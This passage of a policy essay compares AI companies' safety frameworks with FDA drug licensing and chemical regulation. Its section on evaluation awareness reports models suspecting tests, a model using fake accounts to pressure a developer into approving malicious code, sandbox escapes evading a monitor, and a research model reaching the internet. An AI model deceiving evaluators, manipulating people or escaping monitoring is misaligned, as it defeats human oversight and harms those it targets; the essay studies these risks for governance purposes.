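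Version 3.0 extended this approach two weeks later. It requires Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets public goals for safety work. The reports appear every three to six months with some redactions, according to the announcement quoted by AI for Less Suffering. The company also updates its assessments of individual models between reports when necessary.

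| Version | What starts an assessment | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | a fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months | stronger safeguards or a pause if the model crosses a threshold |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | stronger safeguards or a pause if the model crosses a threshold |
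| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | three to six months, with extra updates for individual models | a published risk report, with outside review of some reports |

The main loss in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was the promise to stop. Version 2.2 (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In April, the company clarified that it remained free to pause development even where the policy did not require it, a freedom any company has without a policy.

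Later versions strengthened the reviews somewhat. Since April 29, the policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, to request an outside review of a Risk Report and has required its approval of the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps the roadmap, the reports and the outside review.

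### Was Anthropic right to change it?

According to MarketNews, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: capability thresholds had proved blurrier than expected, regulation was moving slowly, and a company could hardly meet the requirements of the highest safety levels alone. Only the first is an objection to triggers themselves. The other two would apply equally to any burdensome safeguard that one company adopts while its rivals do not.

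GovAI defends the new policy with reservations. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow, though the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react. But this defense implies that the original commitment would have failed once it became burdensome, as Karnofsky had warned voluntary commitments might. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publish a report that describes a serious risk and then continue. The reports don't depend on a trigger, but they restrict the company very little unless a regulator, a customer or its own board acts on them.

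Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that Anthropic staff still gather data, see the numbers rise and then decide by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold, although he thinks their decisions are usually good. In one exercise, teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on a biology problem. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the next biology threshold, but he wants to know what score would have crossed it.

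He disagrees with the company about AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress. A few days before his review, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Faster research at one company may not speed up overall progress by the same amount, so the estimate does not prove that the model crossed the threshold, but it leaves the matter very uncertain. An if-then commitment does not cover that case unless it also sets out who must prove what. Under an affirmative safety burden, the uncertainty would count against the developer.

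Anthropic has sometimes applied that principle voluntarily. In May 2025, it activated the level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that need.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in each of four categories. The company could release only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those rated high or below. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two thresholds. When a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. When a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can reject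 the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

In 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, the higher threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI judged that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The designation required stronger safeguards.

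But an OpenAI research model, rather than Astra, carried out most of the July attack on Hugging Face. The model was about the size of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI did not plan to release it. OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical, so the framework's additional requirement for safeguards during development did not apply. The most serious incident of the year therefore happened below the threshold that was supposed to come before such incidents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August the company described its original 2023 framework as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

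OpenAI's newer rules depend less on thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The stages appear in more detail in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026):

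- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that training a model to behave well is yet enough to prevent harm.
- During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code. Before this stage, staff test the model's behavior and how easily people can monitor it.
- Before external deployment, staff run more safety tests, and outsiders also test the most capable models.

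These reviews don't depend on a trigger, but OpenAI both prepares the evidence and judges it. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but the pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI's safety cases are at an earlier stage than its reviews. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these documents would be as rigorous as safety cases in other dangerous industries. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and is still writing the framework. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards,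 operating practices and investigations of model misbehavior. Requiring such documents would be close to an affirmative safety burden, except that no one outside OpenAI could reject them.

OpenAI also reviews some of its work on a schedule. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, staff reconsider the safety reports on the most capable models at least every six months. They must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk, and they assess the framework itself every year.

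Google DeepMind has kept closer to the original idea. Its first framework, from 2024, set "critical capability levels" and promised to pause development or release, or add further protocols, if a model reached one before safeguards were ready. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it left the safeguards for each level to be decided case by case. Its September 2025 version calls for a safety case review before the external release of a model that has reached a relevant level. For models with advanced AI research abilities, it extends these reviews to large internal deployments. Google DeepMind therefore requires a safety case only when a model reaches a capability threshold, whereas OpenAI wants safety documents for every frontier training run of the kind it describes.

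On November 30, OpenAI proposed a shared industry-wide system, summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each of a series of capability thresholds, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone loses ground to competitors, which was also part of Anthropic's reasoning.

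The trigger in this proposal is a model's capability, which is much easier to measure than its danger. Once a model is powerful enough, its developer must prove that it is safe, even if no one has detected a danger. Proving this is the hard part. OpenAI wants the first check to establish that people can monitor the model, but it has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would be enough.

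### When a model recognizes the test

Monitoring is getting harder, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the report's main results. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

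cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a figure that comes closer to measuring whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior, not just whether the model considers the possibility. Anthropic had investigators examine the model's internal activity during simulated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic did not report how the choices changed or by how much.

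Awareness of being tested may even make a model behave worse. During a test by the institute in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Newer models have behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of being tested (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

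These findings weaken some triggers more than others. If a model breaks into a computer during a hacking test, it has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. Recognizing the test would hide a capability only if the model deliberately performed badly, and the 96% figure is not evidence of that. Tests of conduct are more vulnerable because they are meant to predict what a model will do when nobody is testing it. OpenAI relies on such tests before internal deployment, when a model first gets access to the company's real systems.

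Monitoring a model in use avoids part of this problem but also has limits. In the institute's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The conditions favored escape, since the institute had turned off the model's safeguards and the monitor had access only to its actions, not its reasoning. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Future models may write down less of their reasoning, which would leave less for a monitor to check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous limit for solving problems this way was about six minutes.

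Developers can partly address the problem of models recognizing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. That would prevent a developer from dismissing an alarming result, but it would not help determine whether a reassuring one can be trusted. OpenAI also replays records of real work with its coding assistant, which should be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use than an invented scenario.

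A harsher criticism of if-then commitments is that companies should act as if they had made one years ago. Suppose a company had promised in 2020 to pause if its models ever behaved deceptively or pretended to share its goals. Models have since done these things or come close. According to this argument, companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place. The models need not strictly meet the promise's conditions, because a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

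Defenders of the frameworks can reply that people in 2020 knew much less about which behaviors were dangerous. Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived after a year or two, and a promise that nobody could revise would preserve those mistakes. Some tripwires have also worked, including the ones that led to Anthropic's level 3 safeguards and the stronger protections for Astra. Researchers might also never agree on what would be enough, so the pause might never end.

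These are good reasons not to treat an imaginary promise from 2020 as binding, but they are a weaker defense of how companies have revised their real promises. Anthropic's change to its insider-security rule, for example, was not a response to a discovery that insiders were less dangerous. A company could avoid suspicion about such changes by fixing a threshold in advance and letting an outside body decide whether new evidence justifies moving it.

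### How long a scheduled review takes to find a danger

Reviews by the calendar avoid the problem of deciding whether a model has crossed a line, but they can leave a danger in place for a long time. Suppose that a danger begins at a random moment, that reviews come every *T* months, and that each review catches the danger with probability *q*. The next review is on average *T*/2 months away. If it misses the danger, each further review adds *T* months, and on average it takes 1/*q* − 1 further reviews to catch it. The average wait is therefore

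*T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1) = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2).

With a review every six months that catches half of dangers, the average wait is nine months.

| Chance that a review catches the danger (*q*) | Review every 3 months | Review every 6 months | Review every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 25% | 10.5 months | 21 months | 42 months |
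| 10% | 28.5 months | 57 months | 114 months |

The formula gives a way to judge Anthropic's 2024 decision to test every six months instead of every three. If each review caught half of dangers both before and after the change, the average wait doubled from 4.5 months to 9. To keep it at 4.5 months, the slower reviews would have had to catch 80%. That is possible because the rushed tests had left out basic techniques, but Anthropic has not published the detection rates needed to check. If the quarterly reviews had already caught more than two-thirds of dangers, no improvement in detection could have made up for the longer interval.

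A danger that arrives with a new model begins at a predictable time, so a review before release can catch it without delay. Scheduled reviews are more useful for dangers that develop later, such as when users find a way around the safeguards or a company connects the model to new tools. A policy therefore needs both kinds of review, and Anthropic's first version provided for both by combining growth in compute with elapsed time.

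A company may also detect a danger but be slow to stop it. When an OpenAI research model reached the internet on September 20, the company's monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The job ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

The formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching a danger, which may not be true if every review repeats the same test. Suppose a test always catches half of all dangers and never catches the other half, perhaps because the models that pose them recognize the test and behave well during it. The first review would catch 50%, and later reviews of the same group would catch nothing more. After four reviews, the repeated test would still have missed half of the dangers, while four independent tests that each catch half would have missed only 1 in 16. Holding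 reviews monthly instead of every six months would find the detectable half sooner but would still miss the rest.

A scheduled review that relies on the same test as a trigger will therefore miss the same dangers. To find what earlier reviews missed, reviewers need different kinds of evidence, such as records of real use, the model's internal activity or tests the developer did not design. Anthropic's trust could ask for such evidence when it approves outside reviewers. Reviewers who only check the company's existing results may catch mistakes in the analysis, but they will miss any danger the original tests could not detect.

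## US drug approval: the measured cost of licensing by default

AI companies' frameworks are only a few years old, but since 1962 a company has needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. Economists have spent more than fifty years estimating how much this rule harms patients and how much harm it prevents.

### How silence stopped counting as permission

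In 1937, a US company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a medicine, killing about 100 people. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing ethanol. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which for the first time required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But the drug could go on sale by default if the FDA did not act on the application within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to at most 180 days.

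The thalidomide case shows how much could depend on one official using those 60 days well. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug as a sedative. It was already on sale in some two dozen other countries, and doctors often prescribed it for morning sickness, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had been at the agency for a month. It was only the second she had reviewed, and her supervisors expected it to be easy, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, and she could restart the clock each time Merrell's reply was incomplete. While she waited, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It had harmed thousands of babies in Western Europe. Merrell withdrew its application in 1962.

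The FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when evidence of harm emerged abroad, although people often describe the case as the agency rejecting a dangerous drug. A 2024 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the FDA might eventually have approved it. The article quotes two drug researchers who think that even the stricter 1962 law would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because animal tests would have revealed the danger only in the right strain of rodent. If they are right, the delay protected Americans mainly because people in other countries were taking the drug and their injuries provided the danger signal. An approval requirement can therefore be useful even when its own tests are poor, as long as evidence arrives from elsewhere during the wait.

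The 1962 law began as a response to a different problem. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings since 1959 on companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have passed his proposals without thalidomide, which Merrell had also given to some US doctors for lightly regulated experiments. The law made four main changes:

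- Manufacturers had to show that a drug was effective for its intended use, as well as safe.
- The FDA had to approve a drug before it could go on sale, however long the review took.
- Companies had to submit their plans for human trials, which the FDA could change or stop.
- Companies had to keep records of harmful side effects and report them promptly.

The requirement to show effectiveness also makes drugs safer, because a patient who takes a useless drug risks side effects without any benefit and may go without a treatment that works. Congress applied the requirement to older drugs as well. In 1966, the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate about 4,000 drugs that it had cleared for safety alone, according to a timeline in Pharmaceutical Executive. But drugs on sale before 1938 did not need approval under either law, and the FDA later estimated that companies were still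 selling several hundred unapproved ingredients.

### From the first human trial to the pharmacy

A company that wants to sell a new drug today goes through four stages:

1. After laboratory and animal tests, it sends the FDA a plan for human trials. It may start them after 30 days unless the agency objects, so silence still counts as permission at this stage.
2. It tests the drug on progressively larger groups. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and looks for a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 often involves thousands and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.
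3. It submits the results and a proposed label. FDA staff either approve the drug for a stated use or explain what is missing.
4. After approval, it reports side effects. The FDA can require more studies, add warnings or withdraw the approval.

*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) cites an estimate that the median trial used to support a drug approval costs $48 million, with the middle half costing between $20 million and $102 million. The FDA charged another $4.3 million to review an application with clinical data in fiscal 2025, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

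Even large trials miss rare side effects. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in 1 of every 10,000 patients, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of seeing no case at all, yet about 100 of a million later users would die. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites findings that about a third of the new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later needed significant safety action, most often a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. It also cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of receiving a boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years.

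US drug regulation therefore relies on incidents as well as permission, but the checks after approval are much less demanding than the trials before it. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* reports that 37 of 110 new drugs and biological products approved by the FDA from 2009 to 2012 carried no requirement or commitment for new clinical studies. For those products, the agency depended largely on studies that others chose to run and on reports of problems from doctors, patients and companies.

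### Peltzman's missing drugs

When regulators delay or discourage a drug, no one can identify the patients harmed as a result. Peltzman tried to count such drugs by estimating how many would have reached the market if Congress had not changed the law.

He assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market and that each year they close part of the gap between that number and what they already have. In symbols,

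*n* = *k*(*N*\* − *N*),

where *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *N*\* is the number that companies want, *N* is the number they have and *k* is the share of the gap they close. He estimated *N*\* from earlier prescription sales and spending on doctors, then fitted the equation to data from 1948 to 1962. Companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year, and the model explained 80% of the variation in new drugs.

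Using later sales and spending figures, the model predicted that companies would introduce about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but they introduced 16 a year. Peltzman counted only drugs with chemical formulas that nobody had marketed before, which included almost all the important breakthroughs.

Peltzman checked the result against Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. That is a relative fall of 54%, compared with the 66% fall his model implies for the later years. He thought the British comparison understated the law's effect, since British manufacturers also sold in the United States and might drop a drug that was not worth testing to US standards.

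To measure how having fewer new drugs affected patients, Peltzman estimated the value of the effective drugs they lost and subtracted the money they no longer wasted on ineffective ones. He inferred the value from what people bought and checked it against expert evaluations. The losses were much larger than the savings, and the net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

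His estimate has several weaknesses. He fitted the model to only 15 years of data, and introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. He attributes that earlier fall to market conditions, but if the model is wrong about this, the decline might have continued without the law. Thalidomide may also have made companies more cautious even without a change in the law, and researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries. The British comparison partly answers these objections, because British companies went through the same scare and worked from the same scientific knowledge.

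More fundamentally, Peltzman's article does not count injuries that the 1962 law prevented. He treated safety separately in a longer study. The 5% to 10% figure therefore measures what the effectiveness requirement cost patients as buyers of medicine and cannot show whether the whole law was worthwhile.

Critics of the FDA also pointed to particular drugs that reached Europe first, a delay they called the "drug lag". According to a later Cato Institute article, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while such drugs kept appearing in Britain. The agency approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat from 1962 to 1975, both after long delays. These cases are more persuasive than a count of all new drugs because high blood pressure causes strokes and irregular heartbeat can kill, but the critics chose the areas where the lag was worst.

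The lag did not last, and the FDA now usually approves new drugs before European regulators do. Average review times grew from about seven months in the 1950s to 33 months by 1991, then fell to 19 months by 2001, after Congress gave the agency more money and a timetable. Part of the cost that Peltzman and others measured therefore came from slow reviews, and Congress could reduce it without giving up licensing. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

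### How much harm did approval prevent?

The benefits of the 1962 law are harder to measure than its costs. Rejected drugs aren't given to millions of people, so nobody can count how many they would have injured, and companies abandon many drugs during trials without applying for approval. Thalidomide gives some idea of how much harm drug licensing could prevent, since the United States had several times as many births as any country in Western Europe. But one case cannot show how many disasters the 1962 law prevented, and Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market under the older law.

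The best evidence for requiring trials is how often drugs fail them. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, many because they don't work or cause too much harm. So *p*, the chance in the earlier error-cost formula that an untested product is bad, is very high for drugs, which can justify requiring approval despite substantial delays. Supporters of licensing for frontier AI cannot rely on this argument unless they show that a similarly large share of models would be dangerous.

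### Choosing how many bad drugs to approve

An ineffective drug can look effective in a trial by luck. Researchers conventionally design trials so that this happens for 2.5% of ineffective drugs, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, instead look for the percentage that minimizes expected harm to patients. A 2015 working paper of the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, sets out the calculation.

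They start with the harm that each mistake does to one patient. Approving an ineffective drug exposes the patient to side effects for nothing. They score this harm at 0.07 on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death, using US data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug leaves the patient with the disease, which they score as

(deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease).

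A year lived with a disability counts for more when the disability is worse. Pancreatic cancer is weighted at 0.71, while prostate cancer is weighted at only 0.05 because most men with it live for years and have treatments available.

The trial itself can also do harm. Everyone who takes an ineffective drug in the trial risks side effects for nothing, and if the drug works, a larger trial makes all other patients wait longer for it. The calculation sets the trial size and approval standard together, assuming a 50% chance that the drug works.

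A trial produces a score that averages 0 if the drug has no effect and *d* if it works, and *d* grows with the square root of the number of patients. The FDA approves the drug if the score exceeds a cutoff. With *c*₁ for the harm of approving an ineffective drug and *c*₂ for the harm of rejecting an effective one, the best cutoff is

*d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*d*.

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff lies halfway between the two averages. If rejecting an effective drug is worse, the cutoff falls.

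For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which puts the halfway point at about 1.42. But rejecting an effective drug is ten times as harmful as approving an ineffective one, so the cutoff drops to 0.59. An ineffective drug would exceed that by chance 27.9% of the time. For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group, and the cutoff is 2.25, which an ineffective drug would exceed only 1.2% of the time. This cutoff is stricter mostly because the larger trial distinguishes effective drugs from ineffective ones more clearly. Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile because the disease is common and usually less urgent.

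| Disease | Harm score | Patients in each group | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

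Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer, half of which work. Using conventional trials with a 90% chance of recognizing an effective drug, the FDA would approve about one of the 50 useless drugs and reject five of the 50 effective ones. With the looser standard, it would approve about 14 useless drugs but reject fewer than one effective drug. That could well be a good trade for patients who will probably die soon without a new treatment.

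The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is assumed to be 60% rather than 50%, the optimal rate of approving ineffective drugs rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The calculation also assigns the same side-effect score to every drug, although some cancer drugs are much more toxic than others.

Companies would also respond to a looser standard. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* assumes that a trial costs $200 million. If approval were worth $1 billion, a company with a useless drug could expect to earn $279 million from a trial under the looser standard, with its 27.9% chance of success, but only $25 million under the stricter one, with its 2.5% chance. The looser standard would therefore make it profitable to test useless drugs, and the assumption that half of drugs work would no longer hold. The paper suggests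 that the FDA might loosen its standard for less lucrative drugs, which give companies less incentive to run such trials.

These problems make the percentages too unreliable to use as official standards, but the comparison between diseases is more reliable. A single standard is unlikely to minimize harm when the consequences of each mistake vary so much from one disease to another.

### Accelerated approval

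The FDA already treats serious diseases differently, but mainly by changing what companies must measure and how fast it reviews the results. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the published descriptions of its four faster programs do not mention a looser statistical standard.

Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992, a company can show that a drug improves an early indicator, such as tumor size, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. It must then confirm the benefit in a later trial. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* follows 52 new cancer drugs that entered the market this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA gave 33 of them ordinary approval, 11 left the market, and 8 remained on accelerated approval.

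Later safety problems were common, though most were not severe. The FDA took safety action on 36 of the 52 drugs, usually by adding a warning or precaution. Half of the first actions came within about 2.2 years of approval. Six drugs received new boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons. Cancer drugs that go through ordinary approval are often toxic too, so these figures do not show how much of the risk came from approving the drugs early.

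Accelerated approval gives patients earlier access, but it weakens the burden of proof once a drug is on sale. The approval has no fixed expiry date, so a company that is late with its confirmatory trial can keep selling the drug until the FDA acts to withdraw approval.

### User fees and deadlines

Congress addressed slow reviews with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency promises to decide 90% of applications on time. The deadline for ordinary new drugs was originally 12 months and later became 10. For drugs that offer a major improvement, the deadline is six months. If the agency misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market, whereas the 1938 law would have allowed it to be sold. But the FDA risks losing the fees that pay its staff.

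This pressure affected the timing of officials' decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved from 1950 to 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadline existed, approvals did not bunch in the sixth month.

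The researchers also found that, among drugs approved after 1992, those approved in the two months before their deadline had odds of a new boxed warning 3.27 times as high as other drugs, and odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons 6.92 times as high. They suggest that deadlines leave officials too little time at the end of a review to discuss risks and write adequate warnings.

The FDA disputed an earlier version of this finding in 2008. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but also found errors in the agency's records, and he stood by his conclusion. In his corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed classifications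 could change the result considerably.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied to the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they considered errors in its data and accounting for other differences between drugs, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a professional interest in the agency's reputation, but that does not make the corrections wrong. The link could also arise without rushing if drugs with difficult safety questions take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often.

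Research on other kinds of deadline gives Carpenter's explanation some support. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved during these surges had more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. About 20% of approvals came in the December surges, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). How hard a drug is to review has little to do with when a holiday falls, which makes rushing a more plausible explanation, although officials might leave the hardest cases until the end of the year.

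Deadlines may be worthwhile even if they cause some mistakes, because faster access could outweigh the harm, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. The FDA could keep the deadlines but allow more exceptions, and in 2008 it began to follow them less strictly. The proposed terms for the next version of the program include a one-time extension the agency could use at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

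Congress must renew the fee program every five years, and the current authority expires in September 2027. The FDA published its proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026 and took public comments until October 16. About half of the FDA's budget comes from user fees, most of which expire at the same time. If Congress does not renew the program, companies will still need approval to sell new drugs, but the FDA will lose money that pays its reviewers, and approvals will slow. Companies therefore have a strong reason to support renewal. They also have influence over the program's terms, because the FDA negotiates them with the industry before Congress votes.

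### What would carry over to AI

An AI licensing agency would face the same problem with deadlines. If a missed deadline led to automatic approval, as under the 1938 drug law, the public would depend on busy officials objecting in time. If there were no deadline, safe models could wait for years, as some drugs did. The user-fee program is a compromise that gives the FDA a reason to decide promptly without releasing a drug when the decision is late. AI companies could pay for reviewers in the same way, though they would probably gain similar influence over the program's terms.

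Drug trials also limit the number of people at risk while evidence is scarce, as would the limited trials that Guerreiro and colleagues propose for AI. Limited AI trials would work best for harms to the users themselves, such as bad medical advice, and less well against a model that could help one malicious user start an epidemic, since that person might be among the first thousand users.

Drug trials are much harder to copy for AI. A drug trial estimates the effect of one compound, at a stated dose, on a defined group of patients. Every pill is the same, and researchers decide in advance what to measure. Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation depends on these conditions because it requires a number of patients, a size of effect and a harm score for each mistake. A general-purpose AI model has no single use or group of users from which to draw a sample. The same model may write software, advise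 patients and help criminals. It can harm people who have never used it, and it may change after the test.

Researchers can still run trials on particular uses of a model. They could randomly assign doctors to work with or without it and compare their diagnoses, or run the harmless laboratory test for weapons advice that Karnofsky described. A regulator could license a medical product based on the trial with doctors. But each trial tests only one use, and no number of trials would cover everything people might do with a general-purpose model.

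Trials also cannot establish that a catastrophe is very unlikely. If testers see no failures in *m* independent attempts, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*m*. To support a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, like the strictest one that Wasil and colleagues suggest, they would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Drug regulators can tolerate this limit because rare side effects injure people a few at a time. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, an AI regulator would need a different kind of evidence, such as a safety case.

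A national license would also protect people less against AI than against drugs. Kelsey's delay kept thalidomide out of US pharmacies while Europeans were taking it. A US regulator could likewise keep an AI model out of American hospitals, but attackers abroad could still use it against those hospitals if it were available there.

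## Chemicals in the United States and Europe: two burdens of proof compared

Chemical regulators are responsible for tens of thousands of substances, most of which were on sale before any law required evidence about them, while drug regulators examine a few dozen new products a year. The United States and the European Union have disagreed about who should produce the evidence on chemicals. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical was too risky before restricting it. Under REACH, an EU regulation that took effect in 2007, companies must supply safety data before selling a chemical. Congress changed the US rule for new chemicals in 2016, and EPA has missed most of its deadlines since.

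### Evidence needed to order a test

When EPA began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, and Congress had let them stay there without review. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson 2009), testimony from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains why EPA learned so little about them afterwards. Before EPA could make a company test a chemical, it had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large amounts and exposure was substantial.

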